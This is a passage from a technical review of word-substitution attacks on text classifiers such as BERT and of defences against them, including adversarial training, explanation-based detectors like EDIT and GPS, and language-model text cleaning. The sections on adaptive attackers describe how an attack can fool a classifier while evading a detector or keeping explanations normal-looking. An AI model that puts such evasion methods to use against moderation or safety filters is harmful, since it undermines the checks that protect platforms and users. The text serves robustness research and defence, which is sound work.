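$$-\log p(y \mid v(x)) + \max_{w}\Bigl[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid v(x)) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat v(x))\bigr) - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i)\Bigr]$$

The KL term measures how much the prediction for the mixture differs from the prediction for the original text. Training searches for the weights $w$ that make this difference large, then adjusts the model to reduce it. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms in the brackets.

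An attacker has to submit real words rather than mixtures of them, so the entropy term $H$ steers the search towards putting most of the weight on a single word. Under the PWWS attack, a CNN for IMDB classified 61.6% of reviews correctly without the entropy term and 75.7% with it.

### LimeAttack against defended models

Zhu and colleagues also ran LimeAttack's four rivals against the same models. These are the success rates, with the relative reduction in brackets:

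| Attack | No defence | A2T | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 24.9% | 20.6% (−17%) | 13.2% (−47%) |
| TextHoaxer | 24.7% | 21.4% (−13%) | 13.4% (−46%) |
| LeapAttack | 28.3% | 23.5% (−17%) | 14.3% (−49%) |
| TextHacker | 22.8% | 19.8% (−13%) | 12.5% (−45%) |
| LimeAttack | 29.1% | 24.5% (−16%) | 15.8% (−46%) |

LimeAttack is still the most successful attack against both defences, but it was already slightly ahead without them. Its relative losses are in the middle of the range, so the table provides no evidence that using LIME makes an attack harder to stop.

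There was some reason to expect otherwise, because A2T seems to make LIME's explanations more accurate, which could help an attacker choose better words. Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked highest and measured how much BERT's confidence fell, averaging over deletions of one to ten words. With A2T, the average drop grew from 7.8 to 10.7 on IMDB, and by less than one point on MR and Yelp. LimeAttack's ranking may be too crude to benefit, though, because it uses far fewer altered copies of each text than the 1,000 that Yoo and Qi generated.

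The reductions may understate how well the defences work. Zhu and colleagues' printed formula also counts errors the model makes without an attack, which are 10.9% for ordinary BERT. If that share stayed the same after training, the attack accounts for 18.2 points without a defence, 13.6 with A2T and 4.9 with ASCC. A2T would have prevented about a quarter of LimeAttack's real successes, and ASCC nearly three-quarters.

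But the share probably didn't stay the same for ASCC, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered text. Dong and colleagues' own results on IMDB show how much accuracy ASCC can cost. The attack here is a genetic search, and each cell gives accuracy before and after the defence:

| Model | Unaltered reviews | Reviews under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.5% → 82.5% | 1.0% → 79.0% |
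| CNN | 87.2% → 81.7% | 7.0% → 78.2% |
| BERT | 92.2% → 77.5% | 16.4% → 70.2% |

ASCC makes all three models far more robust, but it nearly triples BERT's error rate on unaltered reviews, from 7.8% to 22.5%. With ASCC, BERT is less accurate than the much simpler LSTM on both unaltered and attacked reviews. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably decide not to use ASCC.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered texts is likely to be smaller on SNLI. Dong and colleagues didn't test BERT there, but two simpler models lost 2.9 and 6.3 points. Zhu and colleagues' formula also limits how large the loss could be. If the 15.8% includes every text that the defended BERT got wrong, the model must have classified at least 84.2% of unaltered texts correctly, so it lost at most five points. With A2T, BERT's accuracy on unaltered SNLI texts fell only from 90.3% to 90.2% in Yoo and Qi's test, and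 it rose slightly on their other three datasets.

The LimeAttack test shows that the protection extends to a search method not used in training. It doesn't show that the protection extends to new replacement words, because the defended models were probably trained with similar synonyms. All five attacks take their replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, as A2T does in training, and ASCC's standard synonym lists come from an earlier attack that uses the same kind of vectors.

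### Training on XAI-Attack's texts

Bayer and colleagues produced training data with XAI-Attack, an explanation-guided attack that puts misleading words in front of texts. They first trained DistilBERT on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding datasets that includes SST-2 and QQP, and then used the attack to alter texts from the development sets. They trained a new model on all of this data and a baseline model on the same data without the altered texts.

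The test was Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark of altered GLUE texts that people have checked. It includes many kinds of attack, so most of the changes were unlike XAI-Attack's. The table shows accuracy on it, with BAE and BERT-Attack as alternative sources of altered training texts:

| Task | Baseline | XAI-Attack, LIME | LIME with word filter | XAI-Attack, SHAP | BAE | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
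| SST-2 | 32.4% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| RTE | 58.0% | 80.3% | 64.2% | 46.9% | 54.3% | 55.6% |
| QQP | 55.1% | 78.2% | 73.1% | 56.4% | 74.4% | 61.5% |
| QNLI | 59.5% | 65.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 29.0% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 38.3% | 41.4% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 36.4% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 37.2% | 48.8% | 49.6% |

With LIME and no filter, adversarial training improved accuracy on every task, with gains ranging from 6 points on QNLI to 23 on QQP. The average gain was about 16 points, roughly twice that of BAE or BERT-Attack. Filtering out words that genuinely indicate a class reduced the average gain to 13 points, but accuracy still improved on every task.

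The choice of attribution method mattered a lot. With SHAP, accuracy fell by 11 points on RTE and 9 on QNLI, and rose by less than 2 points on three of the other tasks. Bayer and colleagues found that the words selected using SHAP had little meaning relevant to the labels. Other changes to the method also lowered accuracy, on RTE with a filter based on how many predictions a word changes and on QNLI with words inserted at random positions.

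The test sets are small. The QQP figures are consistent with a test set of 78 question pairs, so the 23-point gain would come from 18 pairs. The QNLI gain is about nine texts out of 148, which could easily be chance. Bayer and colleagues also tried five versions of their method, and the largest of many small-sample gains is likely to overstate the true effect.

The RTE result is also suspicious because DistilBERT gets only 59% of ordinary RTE texts right, yet after training on XAI-Attack's texts it got 80% of deliberately difficult ones right. The training data included the GLUE development sets and altered copies of texts from them. If Adversarial GLUE contains other alterations of the same texts, the model may have memorised some of their labels. The baseline was also trained on the development sets, but without the altered copies. A fairer test would use training texts made from sentences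 that have no counterpart in the benchmark.

Accuracy on ordinary text fell only slightly in a separate experiment that used LIME with the word filter, by 0.1 points on SST-2, 1.8 on RTE, and 1.1 on both QQP and QNLI. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the biases their method removes raise scores on ordinary test sets. For example, "strain" appears in three negative validation texts in SST-2 and no positive ones, so a model scores better on them if it treats the word as negative. They didn't report accuracy on ordinary text for the unfiltered version, which had the largest gains.

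They also didn't run XAI-Attack again on the retrained models. The experiment therefore suggests that training on explanation-guided texts can make a model more robust in general, but it doesn't show how well this protects against XAI-Attack itself. Zhu and colleagues state in their abstract that adversarial training with LimeAttack's texts improves robustness, but they report no experiment that tests this.

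### Attacks the model has not seen

Tuck and Verma, in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, object that existing defences usually work only against a specific attack or require expensive retraining. Yoo and Qi's results both support and weaken the first part of the objection. They trained BERT with A2T, then ran A2T and four attacks that had played no part in training:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
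|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

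On SNLI, adversarial training with A2T reduced that attack's success rate by 71%, but it reduced the success rates of attacks not used in training by only 1% to 5%. Someone who tested the defence only against the attack used in training would badly overestimate its effectiveness.

On IMDB, the protection did carry over to the unseen attacks, which lost between 19% and 62% of their success, even though PWWS uses WordNet and PSO uses HowNet, another lexical database. BERT must have learned something beyond A2T's synonym lists, perhaps to rely less on any single word. Some of the protection may come from more varied training text. Adding reviews that had been translated into German and back, with no attack involved, to the training data reduced A2T's success on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

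Training against an attack that shares the same source of synonyms doesn't guarantee protection either. TextFooler uses the same counter-fitted vectors as A2T, but it lost only 5% of its success on SNLI after training with A2T. A2T has strict limits on similarity, so TextFooler can probably use many loose synonyms that the model never saw in training. Some of these may also change the correct label, and a defence shouldn't stop the model from changing its prediction when they do.

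This may explain why A2T reduced LimeAttack's success on SNLI by 16%, more than it reduced the success of any unseen attack in Yoo and Qi's test. Zhu and colleagues' limit on word changes usually allows only one change in texts as short as SNLI's. TextFooler can make several, so if training blocks the first, another may still succeed. The two tests also count successes differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

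Training on poor word replacements can make a classifier less accurate and easier to attack. Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes replacements from a masked language model. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text in all four datasets, by up to 2.4 points, and TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. If such a replacement reverses the meaning of a text but the text keeps its old label, the model learns a wrong answer.

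Adversarial training may protect better against texts prepared on an undefended model than against attacks run directly on the defended one. On IMDB, the A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT. When TextFooler attacked the defended model directly, it succeeded 66% of the time. On SNLI, the defended model correctly classified only 42% of the texts altered to fool an ordinary BERT, so the advantage depends on the task. Yoo and Qi didn't test these texts on a second ordinary BERT, which would also have classified some of them correctly.

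### Defending against single-word changes

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; published in *Expert Systems* in 2025) studies attacks that succeed by changing a single word. Its method, SP-Attack, uses gradients to find the 50 words that change the model's prediction on the most texts, then tries these words at every position in a new text. Like XAI-Attack, SP-Attack looks for words that mislead a model across many texts, but it doesn't use LIME or SHAP.

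SP-Defence, their defence, continues training for another 20,000 batches. In half of each batch, it replaces one word per text with the word that should lower the correct label's probability most, according to the gradient. The other half mixes original texts with texts that contain a random word or a word more common in another class. These are SP-Attack's success rates against BERT:

| Dataset | No defence | Random swaps | A2T | SP-Defence |
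|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| MR | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

SP-Defence reduced SP-Attack's success rate by an average of 30 percentage points for BERT and 21 for DistilBERT, although it made no difference for DistilBERT on MR. Accuracy on unaltered text changed little, by between +0.6 and −1.3 points. SP-Attack still fools the defended BERT on most texts in three of the four datasets.

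SP-Attack is closely related to the swaps used in training, since both use gradients to find single words that change the prediction. TextFooler, BAE and CLARE (which, like BAE, uses a masked language model) provide a more independent test. Xu and colleagues ran all three on two models and four datasets, and SP-Defence lowered the attacks' success rates in 20 of the 24 combinations. This is further evidence that training on one kind of swap can help against others.

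Their own measure of robustness shows how much of the protection is limited to the training texts. For a set $D$ of correctly classified texts and a vocabulary $V$, let $A(x,w)$ be 1 if putting word $w$ somewhere in text $x$ changes the prediction, and 0 if it never does. The measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|\,|V|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{w \in V} A(x,w)$$

For BERT on MR, SP-Defence raised the estimated $\rho$ from 86.4% to 99.8% on training reviews, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test reviews. After training, hardly any word changed the prediction on a review the model had already seen, but about one word in six still did on a new review. An attacker needs only one such word, so SP-Attack can succeed on 62% of reviews even when most words are harmless.

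### Bangla classifiers and larger models

Ahmed and colleagues tested adversarial training on five Bangla sentiment classifiers with four datasets. They trained each model on paraphrased texts, on texts translated into English and back, or on altered texts from "all attack families". The combined training gave the best results overall, but the BAE attack still succeeded 51.7% of the time and the TextFooler attack 30.9%.

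These figures don't show how much the training helped, because Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same attacks on the undefended models. They attacked one undefended BanglaBERT model in a separate case study. Paraphrasing succeeded on about 13% of texts there, compared with 16% for the trained BanglaBERT models in the main test. Back-translation succeeded on 14% to 18%, compared with 23%. Because the models and data differ, this comparison doesn't establish whether training made BanglaBERT weaker or stronger. Ahmed and colleagues also don't report the defended models' accuracy on unaltered text.

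It is also unclear whether the combined training included texts from TextFooler and BAE. The models trained only on paraphrases or back-translations were trained on neither attack, and BAE succeeded against them 55% to 56% of the time. Adding the other attack families lowered its success by only three to five percentage points. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Averaged over the training methods, BAE succeeded 40% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64% of the time against BanglishBERT.

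The defended models in all these studies are BERT-type encoders or older, smaller networks, so the results can't show how well adversarial training would protect a large generative model used as a classifier. Ahmed and colleagues note that they had only one consumer graphics card and did not test robustness at larger scales. A developer who only prompts a commercial model couldn't use these methods, because all of them require changing the model's weights.

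## Can altered words be detected and repaired before the text is classified?

Detectors catch most altered texts, and repair often restores the right label, but both make too many mistakes on ordinary text to run without human supervision where attacks are rare. Reported accuracies for detectors that use explanations range from about 75% to 97% in tests where half the texts were altered. If only one text in a thousand is altered, nearly all of a detector's alarms are false. The tests discussed here used ordinary word substitution, misspellings and rewriting by language models, so we can only infer how well the same defences would catch LimeAttack or XAI-Attack.

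### From an alarm to a repaired text

Input sanitisation leaves the classifier's weights alone and works on the text instead. A full system has up to five steps:

1. A detector decides whether someone has altered the text.
2. A locator picks out the suspicious words.
3. The system replaces, masks or deletes those words.
4. The classifier labels the repaired text.
5. If the repair fails, the text goes to a person.

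Some systems stop after the first step, and others skip the first two and rewrite every text.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented DISP, an early repair system, in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. One network estimates how likely it is that an attacker has changed each word. A second network estimates the original word's vector from the surrounding words, and DISP inserts the word with the closest vector.

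Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) needs no such training. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2021) exploits the tendency of synonym attacks to replace common words with rare ones. FGWS swaps each rare word for a more common word of similar meaning and checks how far the classifier's confidence falls. Suppose an attacker changes "storage" to "warehousing" in a technology story, and the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.80. FGWS changes the word back to "storage", the probability drops to 0.15, and FGWS flags the text as altered because the drop is large. An attacker who knows this can use only common replacements, but then has fewer swaps to try.

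Papers usually score detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right, $P$, with the share of altered texts that the detector catches, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If half the test texts are altered, a detector that flags every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A score near 0.67 can therefore come from a useless detector or from one that misses many attacks but rarely raises a false alarm. Huber and colleagues report that FGWS's published F1 scores range from 0.62 to 0.91, depending on the attack and the target model.

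### Detecting attacks from SHAP scores

The attributions that guide an attack can also help detect it. Huber and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM on each of four datasets, attacked it with PWWS, and computed SHAP scores for the original and altered texts. The scores measure how much each of the first 100 words counts for or against each class. Using only these scores, they trained simple classifiers, such as a random forest and a small neural network, to distinguish altered texts from originals.

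These are the best results for each dataset, with FGWS's published scores for comparison:

| Dataset | Texts, half of them altered | F1, SHAP detector | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.91 | – |
| IMDB | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | 940 | 0.94 | – |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The Yelp score is based on only about 188 test texts, because most of the 940 were used for training. On AG News, a two-dimensional plot of the SHAP scores shows why simple detectors do so well. The ordinary stories form four clusters, one per topic, while most of the altered stories fall into a single separate cluster.

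That separate cluster may reflect the classifier's low confidence in its labels for altered text. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, when confidence in the new label is often still low. SHAP scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline, so they also reveal its confidence, and the detector could have learned mainly to flag low confidence. Huber and colleagues found that adding the predicted class as an input made no difference, but they didn't compare their detector with one that uses only the classifier's confidence. If low confidence is the main signal, an attacker can avoid detection by continuing to swap words after the label changes.

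The detector's performance also depends heavily on its training data. A version trained on Yelp scored 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2, which Huber and colleagues describe as comparable to FGWS. But flagging every text would also score about 0.66. A detector trained on IMDB scored 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDB.

Huber and colleagues left transformers to future work. The team behind EDIT, a rival system, later tested the SHAP method on BERT and RoBERTa, where its accuracy was between 64% and 78%. Those tests were harder because they mixed three attacks and used about 1,600 training texts, whereas performance in Huber and colleagues' own tests levelled off only at 3,000 to 4,000. The lower scores suggest that 0.96 on IMDB was a favourable case, but they don't prove that SHAP is a poor signal for transformers. The method was also slow, taking about 18 seconds per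 text to compute its inputs.

### EDIT

EDIT (explainability-driven detection, identification and transformation) carries out all five steps. Its detector uses the model's attention and gradients, along with the frequency of each word in the training data. It summarises each with statistics such as the mean, variance and entropy, and passes these statistics to an ensemble of decision trees. Computing the trees' inputs takes less than a tenth of a second.

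The developers tested EDIT on BERT and RoBERTa with AG News, IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. They trained the detector on texts from BAE, PWWS and DeepWordBug (which misspells words), then tested it on other attacks too. These are the median detection accuracies:

| Attack | In the training data? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | yes | 97.0% |
| PWWS | yes | 92.5% |
| BAE | yes | 83.5% |
| TextFooler | no | 95.5% |
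| TextBugger | no | 94.0% |
| TextFooler with stricter limits | no | 86.5% |

How natural an attack's texts were affected detection more than whether the detector had seen that attack in training. BAE, which picks words that fit the sentence, was the hardest attack to detect even though the training data included its texts. Accuracy improved as the detector was trained on more kinds of attack, but levelled off after about four.

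Finding the altered words was much harder than detecting that a text had been altered. On average over the eight combinations of model and dataset, EDIT missed 39% of the altered words and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. At its rates for BERT on IMDB, if TextFooler changed 13 words in a review of average length, EDIT would flag about 8 of them and more than 50 unaltered words.

Explanations contributed less to this step than a reader might expect from EDIT's name. Explanation scores alone reached an average balanced accuracy of 65%, where 50% is chance. Word frequency alone reached 66%, and EDIT's full set of clues reached 71%. Frequency was clearly better on AG News, while explanations were better on SST-2.

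EDIT still gave the right label to a median of 91% of the altered texts it flagged. It didn't need to find every altered word, because it replaces suspicious words only until the label changes and the detector no longer flags the text. It collects replacements for each word from WordNet, word vectors and a masked language model, prioritising those that are common, preserve the meaning and lower the classifier's confidence in its current label. If it can't meet both conditions, it alerts an analyst.

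This is a word-substitution attack run in reverse, so the 91% needs careful interpretation. When there are only two classes, changing the label always corrects a text that fooled the classifier. A system that reversed the label of every flagged text would score 100% on this measure, so EDIT's 96% on IMDB and 97% on Yelp provide little evidence that its replacement words were right. AG News is a better test because it has four classes, so a repair can produce another wrong label. EDIT restored the correct label 80% of the time on AG News, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three.

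When EDIT wrongly flags an unaltered text, it searches for word swaps that will change the text's label, much as an attacker would. In the developers' test, only 69% of wrongly flagged texts kept the right label.

The repair is also slow. Detecting and repairing a text took 6.94 seconds on average and up to 26 seconds for some IMDB reviews. The developers suggest that a live service should only raise alerts, and that full repair suits work where delay matters less.

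### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma start from the idea that an altered text tends to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where small changes have large effects. Their method, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), therefore changes the text a little more and watches what happens inside the model. GPS was published at the AAAI conference in 2026 and only detects attacks, without repairing them:

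1. It ranks the words by importance, in the best version by the size of the gradient at each word.
2. It masks each of the top 20 words in turn.
3. It measures how far each masking moves the text's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
4. A small bidirectional LSTM reads the importance and movement scores in word order and decides whether the text is altered.

If $e(T)$ is the embedding of the text and $e(T_{\setminus k})$ the embedding with word $k$ masked, the movement is

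$$s_k = 1 - \cos\bigl(e(T),\, e(T_{\setminus k})\bigr)$$

Masking the words with the largest gradients moved the embedding by 0.028 on average for altered texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. Tuck and Verma take this as evidence that the altered words are unusually sensitive. But masking randomly chosen words gave nearly the same ratio between the two (1.88, compared with 1.93), so altered texts seem to be less stable throughout, not just at the words the attacker changed.

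They tested GPS on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as targets. They compared it with TextShield, which combines several gradient-based importance scores, and with a detector that measures how sharply the model's loss rises around a text. These are the average accuracies over the six combinations of dataset and model:

| Attack | GPS, gradient ranking | GPS, random words | TextShield | Sharpness |
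|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |

GPS did best against TextFooler and DeepWordBug, while the sharpness detector did best against BERT-Attack. Ranking words by gradient improved accuracy by about 10 points compared with choosing them at random, so explanations appear to help, perhaps partly because this method ranks the altered words highly. When an attack had changed between one and six words of a Yelp review, more than 80% of the changed words were among the 20 ranked highest.

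The gradient version has another advantage, because the LSTM receives the size of each gradient as input. The gradient of the loss is larger when the model is less confident, so the LSTM may again be detecting low confidence. A fairer comparison would choose the words by gradient but give the LSTM only the movement scores.

GPS needs altered texts for training, so its results on unfamiliar conditions matter. Each row gives F1 under the training conditions and then under the new ones:

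| Trained on → tested on | Same conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.902 | 0.855 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.827 |

GPS transfers much better between datasets than the SHAP detector did, and it also transfers between the two word-level attacks. But when it is trained on misspellings and tested on word swaps, it scores 0.649, slightly worse than flagging everything would.

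These results give some reason to expect that GPS would detect LimeAttack, which uses the same kind of synonyms as TextFooler. It is harder to predict whether GPS would detect XAI-Attack, because that attack inserts a word instead of replacing one.

GPS requires access to the model's weights, but *RTD-Guard*, a detector from March 2026, is designed for black-box use. It relies on replaced-token detection, a task in which a language model learns to spot words that another model has swapped into a text. Detecting synonym attacks is a similar task.

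### When attacks are rare

In all these tests, about half the texts were altered. The share is probably much smaller among texts sent to a spam filter or moderation system, so a larger proportion of the detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose one text in 1,000 is altered, and a detector catches 90% of altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. These numbers are invented, but the detection rate is typical of the results above. Among a million texts, the detector produces:

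| | Altered | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of altered texts, $t$ the detection rate and $u$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)u}$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be right. EDIT's false-alarm rate ranged from 8% to 17.5% in its developers' main comparison and averaged 13%. At that average and a detection rate of about 92%, only 0.7% of its alarms would be right. In a smaller test on BERT, EDIT wrongly flagged 10.2% of ordinary IMDB reviews and 4.0% of ordinary AG News stories.

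How flagged texts are handled then matters more than the detection rate. If a person spent 20 seconds on each of the 50,850 flagged texts, finding the 900 altered ones would take about 280 hours. Automatic repair avoids this work but can lower the classifier's overall accuracy. At its reported repair rates, EDIT would correct about 820 of the 900 altered texts, but it would also mislabel about 15,400 ordinary ones, assuming the classifier had originally labelled them correctly.

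Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. How many attacks it still catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would therefore be more useful than F1 on a balanced set. Tuck and Verma report accuracy and F1 instead, as do Huber and colleagues.

Some services can also receive a much higher share of altered texts. An attacker who runs TextFooler directly on a service may submit hundreds of nearly identical texts, which the operator could notice without analysing any words. If the attacker instead prepares the text on a surrogate model, the service receives only the final version, and the detector has to recognise it among ordinary traffic.

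### Cleaning text with a language model

Some newer defences rewrite the text without first finding the altered words. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces this approach to a method that masks some words and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. The refilled text is less likely to contain the exact words the attack depends on. The method improved accuracy under attack by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug.

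Refilling can also reverse the meaning, since the language model may put "brilliant" where the review said "dull".

According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, DiffuseDef adds random noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text, removes the noise in several steps, and combines several results before predicting the label. *GenFighter* instead changes the text itself by looking for inputs that differ from the training data and rewriting them as equivalent texts that resemble that data more closely. It then combines the classifier's predictions for the new texts.

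*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the logic of such methods with Bayes' rule. If $x_0$ is a possible clean text and $z$ the text after random corruption, an ideal cleaner follows

$$p(x_0 \mid z) \propto p(x_0)\, p(z \mid x_0)$$

The first factor is higher for texts that are common in ordinary language, and the second is higher for texts that could have produced the corrupted text. A string of random symbols attached to a request is very unlikely in ordinary language, so the cleaner tends to remove it. DiffTextPure, the method in that paper, targets such strings. A good synonym is harder to repair because both versions of the sentence are plausible, so the first factor hardly distinguishes between them.

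The paper also observes that its cleaner may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, because harmful requests are usually absent from the cleaner's training data. That could be useful when the cleaned text goes to a chatbot, but dangerous when it goes to a moderation filter, because the filter would approve the cleaned version of an abusive post and the site would publish the original.

A developer can also simply ask a language model to do the cleaning. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner check each text for odd characters, unusual synonyms, strange sentence structure and shifts in meaning, then return a cleaned text and an explanation. They tested this on PromptAttack, which has a language model write the altered texts, with GPT-3.5 as the target:

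| Dataset | Attack success, no cleaning | Attack success, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 40.9% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| QQP | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| IMDB | 38.7% | 30.1% |

Cleaning helped on all four datasets, but the attack still worked on 41% of SST-2 sentences. A stronger version of PromptAttack, which first shows the language model some examples, succeeded on 75.2% of these sentences without cleaning and 48.6% with it.

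Some of the successful repairs are worrying, because a system that resolves contradictions in favour of the overall tone will also misread mixed or sarcastic reviews that nobody has attacked. One altered IMDB review praises a film, criticises its ending, and concludes that apart from this the reviewer hates it. The cleaner changed "hate" to "love", which presumably restored the original, but a real reviewer might write something equally inconsistent. In another case, the cleaner deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a positive sentence.

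This makes any loss of accuracy on ordinary text especially important, but Guan and colleagues report only attack success, the similarity between repaired and original texts, and people's ratings of the explanations, all measured on altered texts. EDIT's developers also tested 500 ordinary texts per dataset. After detection and repair, BERT's accuracy was 91.2% on IMDB and 96.0% on AG News. Without the accuracy on the same texts before EDIT, these figures don't show how much the defence lowered accuracy.

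People also seem to trust explanations that aren't entirely right. The cleaner correctly changed "gaol" to "goal", but wrongly explained that the two words sound the same. "Gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and sounds like it. In the human study, a repair counted as trustworthy enough to deploy if at least one of the two judges trusted it. By that measure, 72.5% of 40 repairs were trustworthy, compared with 42.5% when the model gave its explanation without step-by-step reasoning.

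### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker needs a text that fools the classifier and also avoids the alarm. If $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $D(x')$ is 1 when the detector flags $x'$, the attacker looks for

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x') = 0$$

while preserving the meaning. TextFooler can pursue this goal with a small change. It would send each candidate to the detector as well as the classifier, and continue until it found one that passed both. An attacker who can't query the detector could train a similar one.

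Researchers showed that attacks could pursue both goals with images before they tried it with text. ADV2, from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), changes an image slightly so that a classifier gives a chosen wrong label $c$ and the explanation highlights a chosen area $m$. If $g(x; f)$ is the explanation and $x_0$ the original image, it solves

$$\min_x \; \ell_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x), c\bigr) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{expl}}\bigl(g(x; f), m\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon$$

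The first term measures how far the prediction is from the wrong label, and the second measures how far the explanation is from the chosen one, $m$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the attacker chooses the original image's explanation as $m$, a person who checks the highlighted area will see nothing unusual.

AdvChar has the same two aims for text. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* assumes that the attacker sees the predicted label and the explanation but not the model's weights or probabilities. AdvChar takes the importance of each word from the explanation, even if the explanation is only a colour map, and replaces characters in the most important words with similar-looking ones, changing only two characters on average.

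The researchers tested AdvChar on seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, with three explanation methods. Its highest success rates were 79% on SST-2 and 80% on Yahoo questions, both against BERT. These are the best results from 21 combinations of model and explanation method, so they are a poor guide to typical performance. But they show that a familiar-looking explanation doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

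This doesn't necessarily defeat the SHAP detector too. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so they can't all stay the same when the output changes. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the baseline is fixed, the scores for that class must fall by 0.7 in total. An attack can keep the same words highlighted, which may satisfy a moderator, but a detector that uses the signed scores has more information. But the detector doesn't have the original text, so the attacker only needs to produce an explanation that looks normal for the new label, rather than preserve the original one.

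Converting lookalike characters to standard letters before classification is a simple defence that may also stop many AdvChar attacks. It wouldn't help against real synonyms, which may or may not change an explanation much.

Among the detectors that use explanations, only EDIT's developers report a test against an attacker who knew about the defence. Huber and colleagues tested only ordinary PWWS, and Tuck and Verma tested three standard attacks. EDIT's developers modified TextFooler, PWWS and BAE to accept a swap only if the model's attention $a$ and gradients $g$ stayed close to those of the original text. They measured the change by

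$$d(x, x') = 0.6\,\bigl(1 - \cos(a, a')\bigr) + 0.4\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

and required $d$ to be below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5. The share of texts that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection was often below 14%, and it was often zero at the strictest thresholds.

This is weak evidence that EDIT resists adaptive attacks. Ordinary TextFooler, without the extra restriction, fooled RoBERTa and escaped detection on 36% of AG News texts. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The restriction probably ruled out many useful word swaps without helping much against the detector.

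The description of the test is also puzzling. The attack accepts texts that score below the threshold, and EDIT supposedly flags texts that score below the same threshold. Taken literally, this means EDIT would flag everything the attack produced. Even if the second rule is a misprint, computing $d$ requires the original text, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. A more convincing test would let the attack query EDIT's actual detector and search for texts it doesn't flag.

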